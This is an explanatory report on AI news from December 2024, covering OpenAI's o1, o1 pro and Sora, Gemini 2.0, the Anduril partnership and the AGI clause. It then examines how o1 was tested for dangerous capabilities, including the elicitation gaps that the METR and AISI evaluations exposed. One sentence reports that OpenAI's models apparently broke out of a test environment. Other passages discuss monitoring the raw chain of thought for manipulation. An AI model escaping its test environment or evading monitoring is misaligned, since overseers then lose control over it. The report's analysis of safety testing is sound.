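# AI safety news in mid-December 2024: Gemini 2.0 and OpenAI's "12 Days" releases

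## What happened between 4 and 12 December 2024

Two of the leading AI developers, OpenAI and Google, released an unusual number of products between 4 and 12 December 2024. OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT, released the model o1, a costlier version called o1 pro, and the video generator Sora. Google launched Gemini 2.0, the new generation of its models. OpenAI also partnered with a defence firm, and the press reported that it wanted to drop a restrictive clause from its contract with Microsoft. President-elect Donald Trump named a White House AI "czar", and a Republican congressman asked the leading developers how they protect their technology from theft.

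Zvi Mowshowitz has written a weekly newsletter about AI since 2023. He fears that advanced AI could wipe out humanity and favours regulation, which affects his judgments, but he quotes other people at such length that each issue is also a record of what the field was arguing about that week. *AI #94: Not Now, Google* (2024) covers these days. Google's new model had just come out, and he put off judging it so that people could try it first. He also left OpenAI's safety document for o1 for the next day. He had sent the company questions about it and received no answer, and he was worried that OpenAI might not have followed its own safety policy.

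Most of these systems are language models, neural networks that learn from huge amounts of text to produce more of it. o1 is a reasoning model, which OpenAI trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The training used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. The text o1 writes as it works through a problem is its chain of thought. A longer chain uses more test-time compute, which is computation done while a model answers rather than during training. This mattered in late 2024 because, according to Mowshowitz's summary of SemiAnalysis, adding computation to the initial training no longer helped much, largely for lack of data, but many other ways to scale remained. An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions, such as using a browser or editing code, to pursue a goal. Scaffolding is the software around a model that gives it tools and lets it act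 in steps.

Developers report their safety tests and safeguards in a system card, also called a model card. Testers may work on a checkpoint, a version of the model saved at one point in its training, which may differ from the version customers get. Their results depend on elicitation, the effort to draw out the most a model can do through prompting, tools or further training, so a low score can mean a weak model or inadequate elicitation. OpenAI uses its Preparedness Framework to rate a model's catastrophic risks and decide whether to release it. Such policies rely on tripwire capabilities, abilities such as guiding a layperson through making a biological weapon. If a model shows one, the developer should apply safeguards it agreed to in advance.

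### OpenAI's twelve days and Google's releases

For its "12 Days of OpenAI", OpenAI had promised something new every working day from 5 to 20 December. TechRepublic lists all twelve announcements, and OpenAI's *Advanced Voice Mode gets video* (2024), a newsletter for educators, describes the first seven. Google had no such schedule, but several of its releases came out on the same days.

| December 2024 | OpenAI | Google | Within 4–12 December |
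|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | | Genie 2, which generates playable virtual worlds | yes |
| 5 | Day 1: o1 and o1 pro; ChatGPT Pro at $200 a month | | yes |
| 6 | Day 2: research programme for reinforcement fine-tuning, which adapts a model to a specialist field | Gemini-1206, an experimental model | yes |
| 9 | Day 3: Sora | | yes |
| 10 | Day 4: Canvas, a workspace for writing and code, for all users | | yes |
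| 11 | Day 5: ChatGPT inside Apple Intelligence | Gemini 2.0 Flash; Deep Research; the coding agent Jules | yes |
| 12 | Day 6: video and screen sharing in voice mode | | yes |
| 13 | Day 7: Projects, folders for chats and files | | no |
| 16 | Day 8: ChatGPT search for free users | | no |
| 17 | Day 9: o1 and other tools for developers | | no |
| 18 | Day 10: ChatGPT by telephone and WhatsApp | | no |
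| 19 | Day 11: links to more desktop apps | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, a reasoning model | no |
| 20 | Day 12: preview of the reasoning models o3 and o3-mini | | no |

InfoQ's *Recap of OpenAI Highlights Key Updates in 12-Day "Shipmas"* quotes X user Lukas Haas, who thought that OpenAI had shipped great products but few models, and Google the reverse. He was right about OpenAI, which presented new models only on days 1, 3 and 12. Most of the twelve days therefore had little relevance to concerns about dangerous capabilities. On day 12, OpenAI gave the public a preview and offered early access to safety and security researchers who applied.

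### Anduril and military use

On 4 December, OpenAI and Anduril Industries, an American company that makes drones and other military hardware and software, announced that they would work together on defences against drones. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (2024), they meant to train OpenAI's models on Anduril's data about drone threats, so that the combined system could detect, assess and respond to attacks in real time. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the partnership would help the national security community keep citizens "safe and free". A month earlier, OpenAI's rival Anthropic had partnered with the data firm Palantir to offer its Claude models to American intelligence and defence agencies.

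Some OpenAI employees objected on internal forums the same day. The Decoder's *OpenAI leadership defends military use of AI against internal criticism* summarises messages seen by the Washington Post. Employees asked how the company would prevent the technology from being used against crewed aircraft. One complained that OpenAI was playing down the implications of working with a weapons manufacturer, and another worried about the company's reputation, though some supported the deal. Executives replied that the work was purely defensive and that democratic governments should have the best technology because authoritarian states would pursue military AI anyway. Some employees answered that the United States also arms authoritarian allies.

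The defensive rationale did little to address the point the employees had raised. Software that identifies hostile drones and helps an operator respond has much of what is needed to identify other targets, and Anduril was also developing autonomous drones capable of lethal attacks. The companies publicly described drone defence as a focus, which Axios reported as an "initial" one, but a focus does not prohibit other uses. OpenAI had also relaxed its restrictions on military use in January 2024 to allow some applications, such as cybersecurity, so staff had recent evidence that such limits could change.

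Mowshowitz thought the word "defensive" was mostly disingenuous, perhaps technically true, but everyone could see where it led. He still did not think OpenAI should have refused. In his view, the decision had been made much earlier. He argued that a company that builds the most advanced AI, and so pushes others to build it, leaves its own country's military little choice about using it, and that people who object to this are objecting to the existence of a company like OpenAI. The only alternative he saw was an enforceable agreement between countries. This is a good argument that some military use was coming, but it has little bearing on the terms of that use, which were the subject of the later dispute.

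In early 2026 Anthropic rejected an update to its Pentagon contract because the wording did not meet its red lines on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, CNN's Hadas Gold reported. The Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI announced its own agreement on 27 February, a few hours after Altman told staff that one was emerging, according to Fortune (2026). Before that, Gizmodo reported, 96 employees had signed a letter urging OpenAI's leaders to keep refusing domestic mass surveillance and killing without human oversight. The following Monday OpenAI amended the contract to bar the use of commercially obtained data for domestic surveillance, The Information reported. This written limit was closer to what the objectors of 2024 had wanted, though it came only after a public row.

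### The AGI clause

Two days after the Anduril announcement, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was discussing removing a safeguard from its contract with Microsoft, its largest investor. Under this clause, Microsoft would lose access to artificial general intelligence (AGI) once OpenAI had created it. OpenAI defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Reuters' *OpenAI aims more investment by removing 'AGI' clause with Microsoft* (2024) explains that the clause was meant to prevent commercial misuse of the technology and gave ownership of it to OpenAI's non-profit board.

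The motive for dropping it was money, since Microsoft had put in about $13 billion and an investor has less reason to pay for research if it may not use the best result. Altman conceded, in a remark that DatacenterDynamics quotes, that OpenAI had "no idea" at the start how much capital it would need. Mowshowitz reasoned that most of OpenAI's value would come after AGI, and he suspected that Microsoft was offering nothing in return for a share of that value.

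That same week, OpenAI employee Vahid Kazemi wrote that in his opinion the company had already achieved AGI, since its models were "better than most humans at most tasks". Mowshowitz disagreed, and reserved the term for AI that transforms the world in a way earlier systems had not. Both definitions were too vague to settle a dispute over the AGI clause in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces how the two companies handled the question. Later in December 2024, The Information reported that under an undisclosed 2023 agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI when it developed systems able to earn its earliest investors their maximum return, about $100 billion in total. In October 2025, the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI.

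The clause then disappeared in the amended agreement that Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April. Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but it is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a cap. Willison reads that phrase as the end of the clause, and The Decoder reported the same. It is less clear how much protection was lost, because a threshold of $100 billion in profit measures commercial success, and a dangerous system might never meet it or might meet it years too late. Still, the original idea was that a non-profit board could keep the most powerful technology out of commercial hands, and under the published terms, achieving AGI before 2032 would not end Microsoft's access.

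### David Sacks at the White House

On 5 December Trump chose David Sacks, a technology investor and a host of the *All-In* podcast, as White House AI and crypto czar. Fortune (2024) described him as one of Trump's most prominent supporters and fundraisers in Silicon Valley, with close ties to the incoming vice-president, JD Vance. The post was limited to 130 working days a year, and Mowshowitz expected it to be mostly about cryptocurrency, where Sacks's intentions were clear.

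Sacks had made mixed statements about AI. In a post he had since deleted, he called AI a wonderful tool but AGI "a potential successor species", and said he found it unsettling that OpenAI had made AGI its declared mission. In May 2023 he said that AGI was the one risk to the whole human species, though a long-term one that nobody knew how to handle. Because of these statements, some people who worry about AI were pleased that Trump had chosen him. But in April 2023 Sacks had also said it was premature to talk about regulating something that barely existed. Mowshowitz was cautiously optimistic. He thought Sacks looked far more promising than whoever else Trump might have picked, but admitted that nobody knew how Sacks would act in office.

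The remark about premature regulation has turned out to be the better predictor of what Sacks did. *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that his term as czar ended in March 2026, when he reached the 130-day limit, and that he became co-chair of the president's council of advisers on science and technology. He remained influential, and CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, from September 2026, still calls him a top Trump adviser on AI. He told the broadcaster that fears of harm from AI were "becoming a panic". *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026), whose headline names the podcast, describes the president's "accelerationist AI doctrine". Sacks may well still believe that AGI could replace humanity, but if he does, the belief has not led him to ask the government for safety rules, as Mowshowitz had hoped it might.

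### Kean's letter and a "CERN for AI"

Tom Kean Jr., a Republican congressman from New Jersey, wrote on 11 December to the heads of OpenAI, Google, Meta, Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and Inflection. All seven had made voluntary safety and security commitments to the White House in July 2023, and Kean contrasted these with a list of lapses. Prosecutors alleged that a Google employee with ties to Chinese AI companies had sent trade secrets to his personal account. A hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging and stolen details of its technology, and OpenAI had reportedly not told the FBI. Chinese companies were building on Meta's Llama models. Kean asked each company to explain by 31 January 2025 what it was doing to prevent theft and misuse. *Kean Urges AI Companies to Tackle Security Risks Amid Rising Threats* (Office of Rep. Tom Kean Jr., 2024) also calls for immediate congressional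 oversight.

Mowshowitz welcomed the letter, though its complaint about Llama fits poorly with the others. Better security might have stopped the employee or the hacker, but Meta had deliberately published Llama's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Kean acknowledged that Meta called this open source but said the label did not remove the risk to national security. He was objecting to a business decision, which better security would not address. He also had little leverage, since the commitments were voluntary and a letter from one member is not binding.

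Kean lost his seat in November 2026 (CBS News, *GOP Rep. Tom Kean Jr. ousted in New Jersey reelection bid*). By then, members of both parties were pressing OpenAI about a different kind of lapse. *Ogles and Ramirez Request Briefing from OpenAI Following Serious AI Security Incident* (House Homeland Security Committee Democrats, 2026) concerns reports that the company's own models had broken out of a test environment. Members still usually relied on letters, which did not guarantee an adequate reply. In September, Rep. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, told Altman in a published letter that his reply to an earlier one was insufficient (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026).

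In *My recent lecture at Berkeley* (2024), Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, proposed a "CERN for AI", named after the European physics laboratory that many countries run together. Companies and countries would first build highly secure chips and data centres, then work out how to make AI safe, and only then pool their resources to take it well beyond human intelligence and share the benefits. A single project with a long lead could slow down when safety required it. The main objection is that it would also concentrate enormous power in one place. Brundage accepted this danger but proposed separating where the AI is located from who controls it, with wide public input and more people required to sign off on the most important decisions, much as governments impose duties on electricity monopolies. He admitted that such arrangements do not always work, and that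 he had no full answer to the distrust between the United States and China.

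## OpenAI's o1, o1 pro and Sora

OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, in September 2024 and replaced it with the full model on 5 December. The company has never published o1's training recipe, but it has outlined the main idea, and other developers have since trained similar models and described their methods.

### How o1 works

A developer starts with an ordinary language model that has finished pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text. The developer then gives it many problems whose answers a program can check, such as maths questions with a known result or coding tasks with tests. The model attempts each problem several times, writing a chain of thought and then an answer, and the program marks the answers. The training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make text from successful attempts more likely and text from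 failures less likely, and the cycle repeats. R1-Zero, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, made 16 attempts at each question, according to Stanford's *RL for LLMs Reasoning* (2026), and its responses grew longer as its accuracy rose.

According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), reinforcement learning taught o1 to correct its own mistakes, break difficult steps into simpler ones and try another approach when the current one was not working. Outsiders had to infer the other details of its training, and they did not all agree. *o1 a technical primer* gives the simplest account, in which OpenAI used no explicit search algorithm and the model learned to search within its chain of thought. According to a reader's *Summary of SemiAnalysis o1 Reasoning Report* (2024), OpenAI uses a search algorithm during training to generate huge numbers of attempts, then discards those that fail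 automatic checks.

The need for checkable answers limits what this training can teach. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, wrote that developers did not know how to train models to reason about controversial topics from first principles, and that on tasks without an objective answer they could only train a model to imitate people or win their approval. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described the hope that reasoning learned on maths and code would carry over to other subjects. Mowshowitz, who collected these remarks in *o1 Turns Pro*, thought it carried over somewhat.

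o1 shows users only a summary of its chain of thought. OpenAI wanted to monitor the raw chain, for instance for signs that the model was manipulating the user, and argued that this would work only if it did not train the chain to look acceptable. It did not want to show users a chain without that training, and it also listed competitive advantage among its reasons for hiding it. A longer chain usually gives a better answer, but in OpenAI's plots, which show computation on a logarithmic scale, each further gain in accuracy of the same size takes several times as much computation as the one before.

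### What o1 pro added

OpenAI disclosed little about o1 pro. *Introducing ChatGPT Pro* describes it as a version of o1 that "uses more compute to think harder", available in a $200-a-month plan. OpenAI presented reliability as the model's main strength and measured it by counting a question as solved only if the model answered correctly in all four attempts.

In *Scaling Laws*, Patel, Nishball and colleagues (2024) of the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that o1 pro uses its extra computation to search over several lines of reasoning, while o1 follows only one. They described a few ways to do this. In majority voting, the model answers the same question many times and returns the most common answer. In best-of-N sampling, a separate verifier model picks the best attempt, which works well for sudoku and badly for essays. According to *Summary of SemiAnalysis o1 Reasoning Report*, o1 pro uses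 majority voting.

OpenAI did not confirm this, but the public evidence is consistent with it. In OpenAI's September tests on AIME, a hard American school mathematics exam, o1 averaged 74% with one attempt per problem, 83% with a vote among 64 attempts, and 93% when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000. Voting would also help a great deal on the four-out-of-four test. If o1 gets a question right 80% of the time, it will get it right four times in a row only 41% of the time. A system that took five attempts and returned the most common answer would be right at least 94% of the time, and would be right four times in a row about 79% of the time.

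Riley Goodside, known for his experiments with prompts, described a similar pattern. He rarely found problems that o1 pro could solve and o1 never could, but tasks that worked half the time on o1 worked about 90% of the time on o1 pro. Voting would produce this pattern, since it only helps when the model already reaches the right answer fairly often. A longer single chain of thought might too, so SemiAnalysis's account remains a good guess.

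### Scores and users' verdicts

OpenAI (2024) published these scores on 17 December, for a slightly updated version of o1. All are percentages.

| Test | o1-preview | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 42.0 | 79.2 |
| MATH (competition-style maths problems) | 85.5 | 96.4 |
| LiveBench (coding) | 52.3 | 76.6 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 41.3 | 48.9 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 73.3 | 75.7 |
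| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 42.4 | 42.6 |

The new version also used 60% fewer reasoning tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) on average than o1-preview. It improved most in mathematics and coding, where a program can check answers, and hardly at all in recalling facts. Mowshowitz noticed that it did no better than o1-preview on the tests meant to measure hallucination. These results make some of the early praise doubtful. The economist Tyler Cowen thought that o1 made things up much less often, and OpenAI reported 34% fewer major errors on difficult real-world questions.

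For o1 pro the gains in average accuracy were modest. TechTarget gives 86% on AIME, against 78% for o1.

o1's obvious rival was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized model, which did not have o1's training in long reasoning. Sonnet scored 49% on SWE-bench Verified, according to Patel and colleagues, so o1 only matched it at repairing real software. Users were also divided over which was better. One programmer reported that o1 pro had rewritten a very complicated file that every other model had failed on, and another called it probably the best model for coding he had used. A user who compared o1 pro with Sonnet preferred Sonnet because its code was easier to maintain, and recommended o1 pro only for specialised, PhD-level work. Several people settled on using Sonnet for routine changes and o1 or o1 pro for bugs they struggled to fix.

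Some users complained that o1 pro could not browse the web or work inside code editors, so programmers had to paste their files into a chat window and paste the result back. One user quoted in *AI #94* thought o1's remaining faults came from GPT-4o, the older OpenAI model he believed it was built on, and wished for a reasoning model built on Sonnet. In an early poll of Mowshowitz's readers, most said o1 pro was not worth $200 a month. These were first-week impressions, mostly from enthusiasts, and nobody had run a controlled comparison.

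On 6 December OpenAI previewed a way for customers to apply the same kind of training to its models. In ordinary fine-tuning, a customer supplies answers and the model learns to imitate them. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies problems and a way to grade the answers, and the training strengthens whatever reasoning leads to good grades. OpenAI suggested using it in fields such as law, insurance or a branch of science, and *AI #94* reports that as few as 12 examples might be enough. So few could be enough because the model practises on each example many times and mostly learns to use knowledge it already has. OpenAI has since largely given up on selling such customisation. According to its *Deprecations*, it closed self-serve fine-tuning to new customers in May 2026, and existing customers will not be able to start new jobs from 6 January 2027.

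### Had progress hit a wall?

These releases came during an argument about whether AI progress was running out. Developers had relied for years on scaling laws, which predict how much a model improves with more parameters (its adjustable numbers), data and computation. In late 2024, Bloomberg and The Information reported that large training runs at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had disappointed the companies. *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* (Lee, 2024) summarises the reports. OpenAI's next large model, Orion, was better than its predecessors, but by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Google's new Gemini fell short of internal expectations. Anthropic had promised Claude 3.5 Opus by the end of the year, then removed the date from its website. One likely cause was a shortage of good text, as the supply on the internet was growing more slowly than computing power.

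SemiAnalysis thought the pessimists were looking at one trend and missing the others. Patel and colleagues compared them to people in the 2000s who measured computers by clock speed and concluded that progress had stopped, when chipmakers had started putting several processors on one chip. Besides pretraining, they wrote, developers could scale reinforcement learning, synthetic data and test-time compute. They pointed to the enormous sums that companies were still spending on data centres, though this shows only what the companies believed. They also wrote that Claude 3.5 Opus had turned out well, and that Anthropic had kept it back to generate training data for the cheaper Sonnet.

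Lee, a technology journalist, replied that this came close to confirming the reports. Everyone agreed that Anthropic had trained the model and not released it. Lee argued that Anthropic would have sold the model at a high price if it had been dramatically better, and he took OpenAI's new $200 plan as a sign that customers would pay. Mowshowitz also thought that selling it would have been profitable, but he thought a company might keep its best model from competitors if the model sped up its own research. He found that prospect scarier than AI progress hitting a wall.

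Lee was probably closer to the truth about pretraining. OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Less than two months later, it announced that it would withdraw the model from its API (the service through which developers use its models), and it did so on 14 July, recommending the much cheaper GPT-4.1 instead. But AI as a whole was still advancing, contrary to what some people took the reports to mean. The first strong evidence came on 20 December 2024, 15 days after o1's release, when OpenAI previewed another reasoning model, o3. It scored 96.7% on AIME and 87.7% on GPQA Diamond. On SWE-bench Verified, where o1 had only matched Claude, o3 scored 22.8 percentage points higher than o1, according to *OpenAI announces new o3 model* (2024).

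Extra computation at answer time has limits. The gains from majority voting level off before 100 attempts, according to Stanford, and picking the best of 1,000 attempts requires a reliable way to recognise it. Further training produced the larger advances because it improved each attempt.

o1 pro itself did not last. It reached the API in March 2025 at $150 per million tokens of input and $600 per million of output, ten times the price of o1, as Willison noted. OpenAI scheduled both models for shutdown in the API on 23 October 2026, and by mid-November OpenAI no longer listed either among its upcoming retirements. o3 and o3-pro are due to follow on 11 December. The recommended replacement for o3-pro is a GPT-6.1 model with its reasoning mode set to "pro", so what OpenAI sold in 2024 as a separate model is now a setting.

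### Capability density

Mowshowitz opened *AI #94* by saying confidently that there was no wall, and cited a new paper as another reason to think so. *Densing Law of LLMs* (Xiao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) found that the best capability density, meaning how much ability developers could fit into a model of a given size, doubled about every 3.3 months.

To measure it, they worked out how large a standard model would have to be to do as well as the one under study. They trained small reference models, with between 5 million and about 800 million parameters, and fitted a curve that predicts a model's error on test answers from its size and its amount of training data. Using larger existing models as well, they fitted another curve that converts this error into a benchmark score. Running both curves backwards turns any score into an effective size, the number of parameters that a reference model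 trained on a trillion tokens would need to reach it. Then:

capability density = effective parameters ÷ actual parameters

A model with 4 billion parameters that performs like a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3. MiniCPM-3-4B, a Chinese model from 2024, had about that density, while Meta's first Llama, from February 2023, was below 0.1. The researchers calculated densities for 29 open models using five benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. The natural logarithm of the highest density rose by about 0.007 a day, which gives the doubling time of 3.3 months.

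At that rate, density doubles about 3.6 times in a year and grows roughly 12-fold. A model with about 5.6 billion parameters would therefore match a 70-billion-parameter model from a year earlier. In the paper's own example, MiniCPM-1-2.4B, released four months after Mistral-7B, matched it with 35% of the parameters. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that the trend may partly reflect training on material that resembles the benchmarks. They also left out reasoning models and the computation that a model uses while answering.

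This is a weaker argument against a wall than Mowshowitz made it sound. A doubling of density means that a smaller model can do what a larger one did before, which could continue for some time even if the largest models stopped improving. Lee had noticed surprisingly strong small models and no impressive new large ones, and took the combination as a sign that the old approach was reaching its limits. Better methods can help large models too, but the paper did not show that they would.

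The finding matters more for who can run a given model. If a dangerous ability first appears in a model that needs a data centre, this trend could let an ordinary computer run a model with the same ability a few years later, and the original developer could not prevent that by keeping its own model private. Later work suggests that factual knowledge is an important exception. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) accepts that density on reasoning benchmarks kept rising between 2024 and 2026. But across 100 open-weight models, accuracy on the paper's factual questions at a given size rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, which is indistinguishable from zero. The density trend predicted a rise of 1.29 points. The 5.6-billion-parameter model may therefore reason as well as the old 70-billion-parameter one, but it will probably know far fewer obscure facts.

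### Sora

On 9 December, OpenAI released Sora, which turned written descriptions into video. Users could also upload their own material to extend, remix or blend. Clips could be up to 20 seconds long and up to 1080p, in widescreen, vertical or square format. ChatGPT Plus subscribers, who paid $20 a month, got 50 priority videos at 720p, while 1080p required the $200 plan. Mowshowitz guessed that Sora would be great for a few seconds of something cool and less good for anyone who wanted something specific.

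Demand overwhelmed Sora on the first day. OpenAI stopped new sign-ups, which also shut out Plus subscribers who had not yet registered for Sora, and Altman admitted that the company had "significantly underestimated" demand. Two days later Sora, ChatGPT and the API went down for a few hours.

OpenAI's system card for Sora dealt mostly with preventing misuse, especially nudity. The company blocked sexual deepfakes and sexual material involving children. At launch, it let only a limited group of users upload images or footage of a person, to make it harder to imitate real people. Videos carried a visible watermark by default and provenance data in C2PA, an industry standard format for recording where a file came from. LinkedIn, at least, displayed this data when someone uploaded a Sora clip. These labels help people who happen upon a video, but they do little to stop someone who wants to deceive,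 since cropping can remove a watermark and a screen recording does not preserve the provenance data.

OpenAI did not offer Sora in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom or Switzerland. Altman said the company wanted to offer it there but had to comply with regulations, without saying which. Many people blamed the EU AI Act. Mowshowitz replied that the cause was at least partly two older EU laws: the Digital Markets Act, which restrains dominant online platforms, and the GDPR, which covers data protection. He also suspected the delay might be partly a tactic to influence regulation.

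Data protection law best fits the list of countries where Sora was unavailable. Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, Switzerland has a similar law, and a service that processes pictures of people has good reason to worry about such rules. The AI Act is a poor explanation because it does not apply in the United Kingdom or Switzerland. It had entered into force in August 2024, but its first prohibitions did not apply until February 2025, and its duties for general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025. The Digital Markets Act does not apply in the United Kingdom or Switzerland either, and the EU had not designated OpenAI as one of the "gatekeepers" it covers. OpenAI may still have wanted time to prepare for the AI Act, but it opened Sora to all the excluded countries at the end of February 2025, a few weeks after the Act's first prohibitions took effect.

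In September 2025 OpenAI released Sora 2 and a mobile app. The app peaked at about a million daily users but soon had less than half that, and the service was losing roughly $1 million a day, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*. OpenAI withdrew the original Sora in the United States on 13 March 2026 and announced less than two weeks later that it would retire Sora 2 as well. The website and app closed on 26 April, according to OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*, which also says the company will permanently delete users' data. endoflife.date's *OpenAI API models* lists 24 September 2026 as the date developers lose access to Sora 2, and OpenAI named no replacement.

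## How o1 was tested for dangerous capabilities

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the version of its policy then in force, required the company to rate o1 for catastrophic risk before releasing it. The framework covers risks that could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or kill or severely harm many people. OpenAI rates a model low, medium, high or critical in each of four risk categories. The table gives shortened definitions of medium and high, along with o1's ratings.

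| Category | Medium | High | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Makes attackers much faster at key tasks, for example twice as fast | Finds and develops valuable exploits against well-defended targets by itself | Low |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Helps experts create a known threat | Helps people with basic training create a threat, or experts develop a new one | Medium |
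| Persuasion | Matches typical human writing, such as a newspaper opinion piece | Matches a person who can change opinion across a whole country | Medium |
| Model autonomy | Chains actions together and acquires resources, or does well-specified coding tasks in a small project | Does open-ended machine-learning work that would be a significant step towards improving itself | Low |

OpenAI rates a model both with and without its safeguards. It may release the model only if every risk category is rated medium or lower with the safeguards in place, and may develop it further only if every category is rated high or lower. Testers rating a model without safeguards are supposed to look for the "worst known case", which can mean fine-tuning the model for the misuse being tested. The company's leadership makes the final decision, and the board can reverse it.

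o1's ratings therefore allowed its release. OpenAI still filtered dangerous material out of the training data, trained the model to refuse some requests, and monitored users so that it could suspend those who misused it. Mowshowitz, who went through OpenAI's safety document in *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, thought these measures would help somewhat against weapons, though a banned user can open another account. He expected less from the new refusals on political persuasion, because he saw no clean line between dangerous persuasion and ordinary help with writing.

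### The checkpoint dispute

Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis noticed that, in the system card, o1 did worse than o1-preview on many of OpenAI's own tests. He suspected that OpenAI had compressed the model too much or cut its thinking time to make it more usable.

An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon gave a different explanation, saying that OpenAI had run the preparedness tests on an earlier checkpoint that was worse at following instructions. Roon said the o1 that customers got was "better than the preview in every meaningful way" and was not sure why OpenAI had not communicated this better. When someone asked why OpenAI did not test the current version and revise the document, Roon answered that progress was so rapid that the company had to write more of these cards. Roon added that the preparedness tests were meant more to certify that models were not dangerous than to show off their abilities.

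This defence makes the problem worse, because safety tests of a weaker model do not show that a stronger one is safe. If OpenAI had wanted the scores for advertising, testing a weaker version would have hurt only OpenAI. OpenAI had also promised to run its evaluations "as often as needed to catch any non-trivial capability change", including after training, and by Roon's account the model had changed a good deal.

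Mowshowitz considered all this unacceptable, and he was even less sure what testing o1 pro had undergone. Before he realised that the results were not for the released model, he had written in a first draft that he did not believe the autonomy scores, which showed no improvement over o1-preview. He sent OpenAI a draft on the morning of 11 December and asked which results applied to o1 or o1 pro, but had no substantive answer by the afternoon of 13 December. He assumed that OpenAI had repeated the tests on the final models and that the ratings still held, but said he could not know this until the company confirmed it. That remains the charitable reading, since the policy required OpenAI to do the tests but not to publish every result.

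He also hoped that the American and British governments' AI Safety Institutes had tested the released version, but they had tested an early one. US AISI and UK AISI (2024) report that this version of o1 had trouble calling tools and formatting its output, so their staff adjusted the prompts, added simple ways for the model to recover from errors, and ran the tests again.

The American institute tested o1 on 40 challenges from hacking competitions. o1 solved 45% of them in at least one of ten attempts, against 35% for the best other model tested. On the British institute's own challenges, o1 matched the best rival at the "cybersecurity apprentice" level, with 46%, but did worse on easier ones, with 79% against 90%. The trouble with tools may have lowered o1's scores there, and the institutes acknowledged that a version better suited to using tools might do better on many of the tests. They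 also warned against reading their results as a judgment on whether o1 was safe to release.

### METR's evaluation

METR, a non-profit, tests how well AI models can carry out long tasks on their own. In September 2024, it found that o1-preview did not exceed the best public model it had evaluated, but it could not confidently put an upper limit on o1-preview's capabilities.

METR built scaffolding suited to o1 and found that the model did about as well as people given two hours per task. That was about twice the equivalent time for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The comparison is of overall scores, so it does not mean that o1 could do everything a person can do in two hours. o1 also succeeded at a reasoning task that no public model had managed in METR's tests.

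METR thought the model could probably do better. Its score had risen significantly as METR worked on the scaffolding, and METR judged that about 70% of the remaining failures were probably caused by something other than a lack of ability. In some, o1 used its tools incorrectly, which was harder to prevent because METR did not know which tool formats OpenAI had used in training.

Like OpenAI, METR tested an earlier checkpoint of o1, and it did not have access to o1 pro. Mowshowitz had presumed that METR tested the final o1, since its results were so much better than OpenAI's. The two used different tasks and perhaps different checkpoints, but METR's extra work on the scaffolding is a likely cause of the gap. Mowshowitz also suspected that OpenAI had not elicited the model's full capabilities.

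He thought o1 might deserve a medium rating for autonomy or cybersecurity, though a high rating would have surprised him. He was probably right about autonomy. A low rating describes a model that takes single steps when explicitly told to, which is hard to reconcile with METR's result or with o1's 48.9% score on repairing real software. A medium rating would not have blocked the release, so the practical danger was making the same mistake with a later model that deserved a high rating.

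The public also had to wait for METR's own account. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* dates the o1 evaluation to 31 January 2025, eight weeks after the model's release. METR's evaluations of o3 in April 2025 and GPT-5 in August are each dated the day the model was released.

### Why a test gives only a lower bound

Suppose a hypothetical model fails 60 of 100 tasks, and 42 of those failures are spurious, matching METR's 70% figure. Improving the scaffolding enough to fix half of those 42 would raise the model's success rate from 40% to 61% with no further training. Fixing all 42 would raise it to 82%. METR defined "spurious" broadly and did not expect all such failures to be easy to fix, but it had found with earlier models that a little effort could fix about half.

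Palisade Research, which studies the hacking abilities of AI systems, produced a real example that same week. Its agent solved 95% of the challenges in InterCode-CTF, a high-school-level hacking benchmark, far above earlier results. According to *AI #94*, Palisade used ordinary Linux tools, some Python packages and a prompting method in which the model plans, acts and looks at the result before acting again. It also allowed several attempts per challenge, which by itself raises scores. In the American institute's tests, o1 averaged 35% on a single attempt and 45% when success on any of ten attempts counted. But an attacker can usually try again, and the agent needed only one or two turns for many of Palisade's challenges.

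Testing can show that a model is able to complete a dangerous task, but not that it is unable to, because testers cannot try every prompt and tool that millions of users will come up with. A company deciding whether to release a model needs to know the most it could do for any user. OpenAI admitted in o1's system card that its preparedness results were a lower bound, and Mowshowitz replied that safety required an upper bound.

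Testers can narrow the gap by giving themselves advantages that users will not have, such as a version of the model that does not refuse requests or one fine-tuned on the dangerous task. If the model still fails after a serious effort, ordinary users are more likely to fail too. This kind of testing takes time and access, and testers had little of either before o1's release.

A company can also leave a margin for error. OpenAI's later *Frontier Governance Framework* treats the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on a model's capabilities. OpenAI also reports that it has treated some models as crossing a danger threshold because it could not rule this out. This is a better standard than the one used for o1 because it requires evidence that a model is below the threshold.

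### Tripwires and limit evals

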